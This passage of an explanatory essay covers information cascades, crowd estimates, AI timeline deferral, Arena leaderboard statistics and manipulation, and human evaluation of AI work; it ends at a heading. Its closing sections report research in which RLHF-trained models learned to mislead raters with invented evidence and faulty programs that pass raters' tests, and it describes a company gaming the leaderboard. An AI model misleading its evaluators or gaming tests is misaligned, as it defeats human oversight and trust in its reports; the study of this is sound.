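Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with two urns. One held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held one *a* and two *b*s. The experimenters chose an urn at random, and each participant privately saw one ball from it, which indicated the right urn two thirds of the time. Participants then guessed the urn aloud, one after another, and earned money for a correct guess. Cascades formed in roughly seven out of ten rounds in which the early guesses made one possible, and some of them settled on the wrong urn.

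A participant who repeats earlier guesses may be ignoring the ball she drew, or that ball may support the same guess. *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Çelen and Kariv, 2004) separated these cases by asking participants for their beliefs as well as their choices.

Later work found that people copy less than the theory predicts. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 such experiments to estimate, for many situations, whether participants would have earned more by following others or their own signal. When following others was the better choice, participants failed to do so more often than not. In these situations, according to Weizsäcker's 2008 working paper of the same title, they earned 53% of what they could have earned, hardly more than by choosing at random. The average participant contradicted her own signal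 only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although any odds above 1 to 1 would have justified doing so.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a flaw in this estimate. Weizsäcker had calculated the value of following others partly from how often each urn and signal came up, but the participants knew the true proportions. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used those proportions and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions. When participants should have followed others, they chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%, and earned 87% of the possible payoff. When they should have trusted their own signal, they chose correctly 92% of the time and earned 93% of the possible payoff. Participants were still reluctant to follow others, but this reduced their payoffs much less than the original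 analysis suggested. The typical participant began to follow others at odds of about 1.6 to 1.

This reluctance mostly benefits the crowd. If viewers go with their own trial when the evidence is evenly balanced, instead of tossing a coin, two yeses in a row always reflect two good trials, and the share of wrong cascades falls from 25% to about 16%. If they copy only when one answer leads by three, the share falls to about 7%. Each viewer gives up a little accuracy, which leaves later viewers with more to learn from.

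### When seeing other answers helps

Estimates of quantities follow a different pattern from yes-or-no choices, because people can move part of the way towards others' answers. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as population density and crime figures. The students estimated each quantity five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw nothing, some saw their group's average, and some saw every estimate. Among those who saw other people's estimates, the spread of answers shrank, but the crowd's answer got no more accurate. The students also became more confident.

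The three viewers who estimated 2, 4 and 12 hours, when the truth was 5, show how this can happen. If each of them sees their mean of 6 and moves halfway towards it, the estimates become 4, 5 and 9. The mean is still 6, so its squared error is still 1, but the variance falls from 18.67 to 4.67. The average individual squared error therefore falls by the same 14 points, from 19.67 to 5.67. The individual estimates have become much more accurate on average without improving the crowd's estimate. The danger is that an organiser may mistake their close agreement for precision.

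In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) had 1,360 people online make numerical estimates in groups of 40 and revise them twice. In some groups, each person was connected to four others and saw their average answer. The average estimate in these groups became more accurate, because people with larger errors revised more than those with smaller errors. For example, suppose three raters estimate 2, 4 and 12 when the true value is 5. If the rater who said 4 doesn't move and the others go halfway to the mean, the estimates become 4, 4 and 9, and the squared error of their mean falls from 1 to 0.44. If the rater who said 12 is the one who doesn't move, the estimates become 4, 5 and 12, and the squared error rises to 4.

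Other groups in the same experiment had one central person whose answer everybody else saw. These groups got better or worse depending on whether that person's estimate pulled the average towards the truth or away from it. A widely followed commentator on AI is in a similar position.

Discussion in small groups can improve accuracy further. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) asked more than 5,000 people at a live event in Buenos Aires eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then formed groups of five, discussed four of the questions and agreed on an answer to each. The average of four groups' agreed answers, from twenty people, was more accurate than the average of all the initial individual answers.

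The Swiss students saw only numbers, but the groups in Buenos Aires could exchange reasons, so a person who knew roughly how tall one storey is could help the others estimate better. The groups also worked separately, so errors that members of one group came to share could still cancel against those of another. The gain in Becker, Brackbill and Centola's experiment arose because more accurate people were less willing to change their estimates.

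That last condition is doubtful for judgements of AI. People who estimate everyday quantities have had some feedback on similar guesses, so their confidence may track their accuracy. The viewers of the video have had no such feedback, and the most stubborn may simply be the most enthusiastic or the most hostile. None of these three experiments asked about AI capabilities.

### Pledges to start-ups

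Equity crowdfunding provides evidence from outside the laboratory, with larger sums at stake. Many people each buy a small share of a young company through a website, and later investors can often see what earlier ones pledged. *Herding in equity crowdfunding* (Åstebro, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) analysed 69,699 pledges to 710 campaigns on the British platform Seedrs between 2012 and 2016.

Popular companies attract pledges whether or not investors copy each other, so Åstebro and colleagues compared pledges made at different times within the same campaign. When the most recent pledge was twice as large, the next was 10.6% larger on average, or £127 on a typical pledge of £1,202. Because news about a company could also make neighbouring pledges rise together, the researchers then used differences in pledge size that stem from investors' wealth, which other investors could not see, and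 found a similar effect of 15.4%. The longer a campaign went without a pledge, the smaller and less likely the next one became.

This is how rational investors would behave if they treated a large pledge as good news and a long silence as mildly bad news. Åstebro and colleagues conclude that their findings fit rational learning and contradict pure herding, in which people invest merely because others do. But rational learning can still lead to bad results, because investors see every pledge but can't see how many visitors looked at a campaign and left. A good company that gets few visitors in its first days therefore looks like one that many people have rejected, which puts off later visitors who might have liked it. In the model, these negative cascades cause many campaigns for profitable projects to fail, while fewer bad projects succeed through a lucky start. Åstebro and colleagues also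 cite two experiments in which a small initial contribution, such as $5, made a campaign less likely to reach its goal.

All the Seedrs campaigns began under an all-or-nothing rule, which returns everyone's money if pledges don't reach a stated goal by the deadline. This rule changes the incentive to follow others. Suppose a backer who pledges £100 to the company from the video will gain £100 if its system works and lose £100 if it doesn't, and she thinks there is a 40% chance that it works. If the company keeps whatever it raises, her expected result is 0.4 × £100 − 0.6 × £100, a loss of £20, so she doesn't pledge. Now suppose the campaign is all-or-nothing. It would reach its goal 90% of the time if the system works, because later backers would find favourable evidence, but only 30% of the time if it doesn't. Her expected result is then 0.4 × 0.9 × £100 − 0.6 × 0.3 × £100, a gain of £18.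 She does better because the company takes her money only if enough other people also pledge, and when they do, there is a two in three chance that the system works.

This protection is strongest when the goal is far away, because many later backers must still approve the campaign. When the goal is nearly met, the campaign will probably succeed whether the company is good or bad, so the backer's expected loss is again almost £20. But a goal that is still far away near the deadline is a bad sign, because it means earlier visitors have held back. Åstebro and colleagues combine these effects in the ratio of money still needed to time remaining. Their model predicts that backers pledge most at intermediate ratios, when a campaign has started well but still has some way to go.

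The example also shows that a pledge may be weak evidence of the backer's opinion. She pledged although she thought the system would probably fail, so an organiser who counted her pledge as a vote for its abilities would misread her opinion.

### Where AI timelines come from

In discussions of AI, a person's *timeline* is their estimate of when AI will reach some very advanced level, such as the ability to do most human work. Few people have time to build such an estimate from the evidence. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the concern that people treat one another's timelines as independent impressions when they may all derive from the same ten or so people. The community could then become far too confident because its members hear the same few views repeated. This is the double counting described above, and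 it can happen even when everyone is honest and trusts the right people.

The post invited readers to take a survey, and 91 users of that forum and of LessWrong, a related website, responded in October 2022. They named, in order, the three people they deferred to most on timelines. In the results, published in March 2023, the two most common answers were the respondent's own independent view and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecast known as "biological anchors" for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Each was at least twice as common as any other answer. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each named roughly twice as often as anyone further down. Giving first choices more weight than third choices barely changed the ranking.

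Even these names are not fully independent. The survey's organisers thought some relied on similar assumptions, and they grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors forecast together.

The survey supports the concern, though it can't establish how widespread the problem is. Respondents volunteered, so they may not resemble other users of the forums, let alone the public. They did not report how much weight they gave to each name. Many said they relied on their own view, but this answer is hard to trust because people in these circles admire independent thinking and so have a reason to claim it. One respondent later suspected that what they had called an independent view was based on confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from acquaintances.

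Deferring to a few people can still lead to the right answer. In the discussion below the post, one reader recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. He traced their belief to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. By the reader's account, Hassabis was right, and AI passed the threshold about a year later. But the dozen endorsements added almost no evidence beyond Hassabis's own opinion, and they would have sounded just as convincing if he had been wrong.

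### Collecting judgements in a better order

An organiser can prevent much of this damage by changing when raters see one another's judgements. The simplest step is to record everyone's private answer before any discussion. Raters can then talk and revise their answers, and the organiser should keep both sets. If the estimates converge without changing the average, the raters agree more but their average is no more accurate. If the average changes, the organiser can ask which arguments changed it. Asking for probabilities rather than a yes or no preserves more of what each rater knows.

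Private answers are harder to obtain when people arrive over days or weeks, as they do on voting sites, but the organiser can delay showing the totals. Banerjee shows that people who don't yet know their place in the queue may all agree to stop the first few from seeing any earlier choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better to withhold the first group's choices until that group is complete. In the example with 70% trials, if eleven viewers answer without seeing one another's answers, their majority is right 92% of the time. Later viewers who see those eleven answers can do at least as well by following the majority, compared with 75% when everyone sees all earlier answers from the start. The first eleven can't learn from others, which matters to investors with money at risk but hardly matters in a poll.

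Never letting raters see one another's judgements would waste information, but showing only a total is a poor way to share it. Seedrs is one of the few crowdfunding platforms that list individual pledges, and a visitor can learn more from the size and timing of those pledges than from their sum. Åstebro and colleagues think investors on other platforms would benefit from the same detail.

When people have already heard the prominent opinions, as most AI forecasters have, the organiser's remaining option is to ask for their sources. The forum post recommends saying whom you defer to and how, rather than only giving a date. A person might say that she spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's framework, or that she adopts Cotra's forecast because Cotra seems to have thought about it most. If ten people give the second answer, the organiser can count them as one forecast by Cotra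 and ten opinions about whom to trust.

However, people don't always know where their views come from. As one commenter on the post observed, someone who accepts a technical argument may believe she has weighed it herself when in fact she trusts the person who made it. She may also have heard only the arguments the speaker chose to pass on. Asking what evidence would change her mind, and whether she has looked for it, is a better check than asking whether her view is her own.

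## What do crowd votes between chatbots measure?

The best-known crowd judgement of AI systems is the leaderboard of Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt and two unnamed AI models answer it side by side. The site reveals the models' names only after she votes for the better answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad. Arena says that anonymity, new prompts and changing users are meant to reduce bias. Arena (2026) reports that its general text leaderboard had collected 9,241,799 votes on 427 models by 22 November 2026. Arena also ranks models that make images and video, search the web or write software. In June, it counted more than 82 million votes and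 10 million monthly users across everything it runs.

These voters judge under better conditions than the hundred viewers of the demonstration video. They choose the tasks themselves, so a model's developer can't pick tasks that make the model look good, and different voters mostly see different evidence.

### From votes to scores

Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because a model that meets weak opponents wins more often. Arena instead uses a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every model a positive strength π and assumes that

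P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

The odds that A beats B are then π_A to π_B, so odds multiply along a chain of opponents. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, B wins 75 of 100 against C, and A never meets C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 and 3 to 1, so the formula predicts that A would beat C at odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time.

Arena publishes the logarithm of a model's strength, multiplied by 400, plus a constant. With *R* for this score, the formula becomes

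P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)/400)).

Gaps between scores now add up instead of multiplying. In the example, A is 70 points above B and B is 191 above C, so A is 261 above C. The constant cancels out of every gap, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

| Gap in points | Win rate of the higher model |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51.0% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 26 | 53.7% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
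| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% (10 to 1) |

Published conversions from rating gaps to win rates are sometimes wrong. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) converts a 50-point gap to 53%, which is what the formula gives with *e* (about 2.718) in place of 10.

With hundreds of models, no set of scores reproduces the record of every pair. Arena chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, and counts a tie as half a win for each side. These scores can hide cycles in the votes. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time and over equally many votes, all three receive the same score, and the formula wrongly predicts an even contest for each pair.

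Ranks can make models look further apart than their scores do. On 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1,527 points, ahead of its Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. By the formula, voters would prefer Carbon in 51 out of 100 comparisons. Distinguishing that from an even split with 95% confidence would take about 9,500 direct votes between the two, though votes against shared opponents also help. The model in tenth place had 1,501 points, and voters would prefer Carbon to it only 54% of the time.

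### A taste that voters share

Arena's design largely prevents the copying that starts an information cascade. Visitors don't see how others voted on the two answers or which models wrote them. The voting isn't perfectly blind, because regular visitors may recognise a model's style or may have looked at the leaderboard first. But Arena voters have far less opportunity to copy one another than investors on a crowdfunding site do.

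Private voting doesn't correct for tastes that voters share. Suppose two models are equally good, but 55% of voters prefer one because it writes longer answers with headings and bullet points. A million votes would measure that 55% to within about a tenth of a percentage point, and the rating formula would turn it into a lead of 35 rating points, which is more than the gap between first and tenth place on the current leaderboard.

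LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, tried to remove part of this effect with a method called *style control*. It adjusts the scores for the length of each answer and for its headers, bold text and lists. In effect, the formula receives extra terms:

log-odds that A wins = difference in strength + (weights × differences in style)

The fit estimates both the weights and the models' strengths from the votes. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, it attributes the extra wins to length, and the wordy model in the example loses its 35 points. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had ranked surprisingly high before LMSYS applied the adjustment. They then fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

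Style control can correct too much or too little. An answer may be long because it contains more useful information, in which case the adjustment removes credit the model deserved. The adjustment can also miss features that are harder to count than headers and bold text, such as a confident tone or mild flattery. If voters tend to prefer confident answers, a model that never expresses doubt keeps whatever advantage this gives it.

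Companies have a reason to aim at such tastes. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score that put one of them, Maverick, in second place. That score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the version Meta released to the public. The Verge reported the discrepancy under the headline "Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks". Arena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and the released version later placed far lower. Nobody outside Meta can say how much of the drop was due to style alone.

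### An average over whom?

Voters also differ, and a single ranking averages over their differences. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If model A won 60% of its comparisons with model B in English and 40% in other languages, its lead would fall from 36 rating points with the 2023 mix of prompts to 9 with the 2025 mix, even if neither model changed.

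The prompts are also skewed. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations that contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. They also looked at about 197,000 prompts that Arena had sent to their own models over several months, and found that removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the total by a fifth.

Moondra and colleagues measured disagreement between groups in about 89,000 Arena votes that had a winner, covering 52 models and 116 languages. Opposing votes on the same pair of models cancelled out 72% of the votes. A 64 to 36 split would produce the same figure, so it mostly means that the models were fairly close.

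Their results by language are more informative, because rankings fitted to a single language separated the models much more sharply than rankings fitted to random groups of votes. Grok-4 was among the top five overall but last of 52 among voters who wrote in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. However, the researchers accepted groups with as few as 50 votes and tested each ranking on the same votes that had produced it, so some of the more extreme placings may be due to chance.

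They propose publishing a few rankings instead of one, and report that five rankings "cover" over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the single global ranking. This comparison favours the five, because a vote counts as covered if any of them predicts it well enough. At the loosest useful setting, where a ranking only has to give the vote a 50% probability, any ranking and its exact reverse would together cover every vote. A ranking by Arabic speakers would still be more useful to a visitor who writes in Arabic, if enough of them have voted.

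### Careless votes and narrow leads

Nobody pays Arena's visitors to vote carefully. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) tested how much careless votes would change the rankings. They took 55,000 public Arena votes on 64 models, treated them as correct, and replaced a share of them with random votes. Of the three models they followed, with 10% random votes, one rose from 39th to 34th place, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed in 21st.

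Opposite directions are to be expected from noise. If a tenth of the votes are coin tosses, a model that really wins 60% of the time appears to win 59%, and its 70-point lead shrinks to 63. Random votes narrow the gaps across the whole leaderboard without favouring any model. Models change rank when their scores are close or they have few votes, and the three test models together appeared in less than a tenth of the data. Random votes should therefore do less harm on a leaderboard with nine million votes than in this experiment. Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody has measured what share of real votes are careless.

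The obvious remedy is to discard voters who disagree with everyone else, but it may remove good ones. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and rated thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives and writing style separately. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is complete agreement, their best result was 27, and some results were below zero. An honest voter with unusual taste and a bored one who clicks at random can look much the same. (Weighting voters by measured skill is a different remedy, and it needs questions with known answers.)

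Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, studied how few votes need to be removed to change which model ranks first. Their method estimates how strongly each vote affects the gap between two models' scores, removes the most influential votes and recalculates all the scores. This recalculation confirms any change the method finds, but the method may miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the leader.

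| Data | Removals that change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| Professional tennis matches | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human raters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, a version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets have the most influence on the Bradley-Terry fit because each vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to the difference between the result and the model's predicted chance of winning. If a model is predicted to win 95% of the time, the pull on its score is 0.05 upwards after a win and 0.95 downwards after a loss.

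Huang and colleagues looked for the worst possible removals, so their result doesn't show that two careless visitors can decide who leads. Removing two votes at random would almost never matter. In basketball, where nobody doubts who won each game, removing 17 games out of more than 100,000 also changes the top team. The test detects a lead too narrow to mean much, and the top two on Chatbot Arena, both versions of GPT-4, were practically tied.

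MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with answers judged by experts, was much steadier. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and the quality of the questions explain this. MT-bench also compared only six models, which likely helped because adjacent models tend to be further apart in a ranking of six than in a ranking of dozens.

### Deliberate distortion

A company or its admirers could also try to manipulate the ranking. Zhao and colleagues tested three models and found that each rose at least four places when 10% of votes dishonestly favoured it. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models to simulate dishonest voting, prompts chosen to suit one model, and the entry of extra models whose results shift other models' scores.

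Each kind of manipulation could lift some models by 15 to 20 places, and prompts and extra models together lifted one by 45. These were the largest effects, and they came from manipulating up to 10% of the votes or adding up to ten models. Manipulating less than 2% of the votes could lift a model by two or three places. Models just below a group with very similar scores were the easiest to move.

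For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues didn't try any of this on the live site. They found that the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. If that holds, an attacker would now need about 185,000 votes, or 2% of today's text votes, which would be a serious obstacle for an individual but less so for an organised group. Arena's newer leaderboards have far fewer votes, so they are more exposed.

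Even when nobody cheats, a model's rank depends partly on which other models are included. Fleisig and colleagues removed whole families of models from the data and found that this could move an unrelated model one to four places relative to the remaining models. Removing the same number of votes at random explained some of these shifts but not all. The set of competitors also keeps changing. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists eight models that joined the search leaderboard on 13 October alone.

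Arena already screens for automated voting, limits the number of votes from one internet address and compares each visitor's voting pattern with past patterns. Fleisig and colleagues recommend several additions:

- verified accounts, and checks for voters whose choices always help the same model
- limits on viewing many comparisons without voting
- equal weight for groups of similar prompts, so that a flood of one kind can't dominate
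- limits on entering many similar models at once

They also tested a version of the formula that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. With this version, the largest gain from extra models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Verified accounts also have a drawback, because some visitors will leave rather than register, and Arena depends on having many visitors.

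### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues made a more specific accusation about Arena's own rules, which they said let a few companies test many unreleased versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Most of them worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models Arena ranks, and the paper discloses this. In data from January to March 2025, they found 27 private versions from Meta, all in the month before Llama 4's release, 10 from Google, and none from universities.

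Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Both accounts may be true, because a policy open to everyone still favours companies that know about it and have dozens of versions to submit.

How much a company gains depends on whether its versions really differ. If it submits identical copies, their scores vary only by chance, with a standard deviation *s*. On average, the top-scoring of two copies will score 0.56*s* too high, the top of ten 1.54*s*, and the top of fifty 2.25*s*. With 3,000 votes per copy against evenly matched opponents, *s* is about 6 points, so the top of fifty would score about 14 points too high. Arena's own analysis for fifty tests and 3,000 votes gives a similar figure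 of about 11 points.

Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. By the same arithmetic, those gains require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread themselves and that the result therefore shows nothing about Arena. This objection is sound with regard to the size of the effect.

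The boost from lucky test votes also shrinks if Arena pools them with new votes on the published version, because the new votes are not selected for being favourable. A boost of 11 points from 3,000 test votes would fall to 5.5 after 3,000 new votes and to about 1 after 27,000.

Singh and colleagues then ran a test on the live site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so Arena is right that the gap is ordinary statistical noise. But a company that could hide the lower score would still have gained several places without improving its model. Two versions that did differ scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, although their margins of error also overlapped.

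The advantage from real differences lasts, but the two sides disagree about what makes a model better. Arena says that helping developers find their best version is good, and that any sizeable gain must come from substantial improvement. Singh and colleagues suspect that companies are making their models better at Arena but at little else. To test this, they trained three copies of a small model on equal amounts of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena. On Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a rival model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data did not make the model better in general.

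Arena replied that the claimed gain of 112% (from 23.5 to 49.9) doesn't apply to its leaderboard, because an AI model, not people, judged the answers on Arena-Hard. That objection is fair for the number itself, but Singh and colleagues had already noted that Arena-Hard rankings have a correlation of 98.6% with Arena's human ones. Their experiment makes it plausible that a company can train for Arena's prompts without making its model better elsewhere, but it doesn't show how much of any real company's score came from such training. Arena's estimate of 11 points is about luck, so it doesn't rule out gains from such training.

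The companies with the most models on the site also receive the most data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI together received about 40% of it. Arena complained that the paper credits open models with only 8.8% of the activity, and said the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this difference arises because the paper counts fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models whose makers publish only the trained weights (29.7%). Together they come to 38.6%.

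Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps its score from older prompts, and that score may no longer be comparable with the scores of models that voters still see. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also said that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the published score provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. It did not accept the paper's main recommendation to publish every private result.

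In September 2025 Arena began selling evaluations to businesses, including the laboratories it ranks, and by June 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million. Nothing in the dispute suggests that Arena changes scores for money, but its financial interest gives outsiders more reason to want the hidden test results published.

### What a high score supports

A high Arena score is good evidence that users preferred a model's answers to those of its competitors on the prompts they chose to write. Arena claims little more than this. Its text leaderboard appears under the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", and when the project became a company, Arena's *new beta* promised a ranking that would "faithfully reflect our community’s preferences by design". An average over millions of such preferences is valuable to somebody who wants a pleasant and useful assistant for everyday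 writing, and no test with an answer key could supply it.

The score is much weaker evidence that the answers are correct. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so a persuasive mistake can win their vote. In a separate test, Arena's staff gave more than 80 models questions that rested on nonsensical premises. The share of answers that clearly challenged the premise ranged from 2% to 91% across models. Someone who asks such a question in earnest hasn't noticed the problem and may well prefer an answer that accepts the premise. Voters who notice that both answers are wrong can mark both as bad, but a ranking built from wins and losses has no obvious way to count such votes, and Moondra and colleagues left them out of theirs.

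Votes on short conversations also reveal little about how well a model does long, difficult work. In November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had tested early in the year, scored one point higher than the newer Claude Fable 5.2 on the text leaderboard. People can find two models equally agreeable to talk to even when only one can finish a week-long software project.

When used to judge risk, crowd votes may even favour the more dangerous model. People vote for the answer they like, but that answer may harm other people, and only later. Someone who wants help with a dangerous plan will probably prefer a model that helps to one that refuses, and their vote will raise the more dangerous model's score.

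## Can people judge AI work that they could not have done themselves?

Most of the hundred viewers of the demonstration video couldn't have written the software they saw, but that alone doesn't make them bad judges of it. Recognising good work is often easier than producing it. For example, someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check a finished grid. Most crowd judgements of AI rely on this advantage, but for some kinds of work judging is only slightly easier than producing, or no easier at all. Training an AI system to win people's approval may reduce the advantage further.

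### When checking is easier than doing

Work is easiest to check when it consists of small steps that a reader can judge one at a time. A reader who could never have found a mathematical proof may still be able to follow each line, and one false line is enough to reject the proof. Code that comes with tests is similar, since anybody can run the tests and see whether they pass.

However, tests cover only what their designer thought of. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) looked at incorrect programs that had passed a weak set of tests. AI models that read the code were good at recognising failures in programs written by a small model, but did only somewhat better than chance on those written by two models from leading AI companies. The paper presents this as a reason for further research rather than as a result, and it didn't test human readers.

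A long report is harder to check because a single false claim is easy to miss among many true ones. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher et al., 2026) tested AI answers to questions about news and politics. Answers from Claude Opus 4.7 contained 17 checkable claims on average, and an automated judge marked at least one claim as false in 41% of the answers. If one of an answer's 17 claims is false, a reader who checks three at random has an 18% chance of finding it. To be sure of finding it, the reader would have to redo most of the research.

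Advice is harder still to judge, because its quality depends on what happens later and on options the adviser never mentioned. Safety claims can be the hardest to judge. "This model will not help anyone build a weapon" covers every request that anyone might make, so a hundred refusals support it only weakly. The rater can't see whether a request nobody tried would have succeeded.

The difficulty of the task matters too, even if the check stays the same. Let α be the share of attempts that are correct and ε the chance that a wrong attempt passes the check, and suppose that correct attempts always pass. Then the share of wrong answers among those that pass is

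(1 − α)ε / [α + (1 − α)ε].

Suppose a check passes every correct attempt and 10% of wrong ones. About 9% of the answers that pass are wrong if half of all attempts are correct, and about 66% are wrong if only 5% of attempts are correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the formula behind these figures and reports the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts re-examined answers that had passed a practical check and found that 28% were wrong on the problems that needed the fewest attempts and 49% on those that needed the most. Approval is therefore weakest as evidence on tasks at the edge of a system's ability, which are the tasks people most want to know about.

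### How approval selects for errors that people miss

The errors described so far have been accidental. But companies also train AI models on people's judgements, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters judge a sample of the model's answers. The company then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and adjusts the first model to give answers with high predicted approval more often.

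Training makes errors that raters notice rarer, because they lower approval, but it doesn't discourage errors that raters miss. Suppose that 60 of a model's 100 answers are correct, 30 contain an obvious error that raters catch 90% of the time, and 10 contain a subtle error that they catch 20% of the time. If training kept only the approved answers, and raters approved every correct one, the remaining answers would on average be 60 correct ones, 3 with an obvious error, and 8 with a subtle error.

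| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 85% | 90% |
| Subtle errors as a share of all errors | 25% | 73% | 96% |
| Wrong answers that a rater catches | 73% | 39% | 23% |

The model has become much better, and its remaining errors are much harder to see. Adding more raters would not help people catch them. If 101 independent raters voted on each answer, the majority would reject almost every obvious error but approve almost every subtle one, because most raters would miss the subtle errors.

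Real training can change a model's answers as well as filter them. A model that can't find the right answer may still win more approval by arguing better for a wrong one.

### An experiment with misled raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this happens. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write tests and run the program. Raters earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

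The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using either a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena or one based on earlier judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that raters mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate, before → after training | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after |
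|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, earlier judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training the models raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the models were right. The raters kept making an effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

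These changes would have a larger effect on a crowd's majority vote than on individual judgements. If every wrong answer were equally convincing and raters judged independently, a majority of 101 raters would have accepted about 3% of the wrong answers in the second row of the table before training. They would have accepted nearly all of them afterwards, because the individual acceptance rate rose from below one half to above it. For the programs, the majority would have gone from accepting almost no wrong answers to accepting about a third. The actual changes would be smaller because real answers differ in how convincing they are.

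After training, the reading model's invented evidence was more plausible and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Some faulty programs passed every test a rater wrote but fewer of the official tests than the earlier versions had. The later programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on their own simple tests. When the researchers instead rewarded correctness directly, the models were right more often and misled raters far less when wrong.

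### Was the training realistic?

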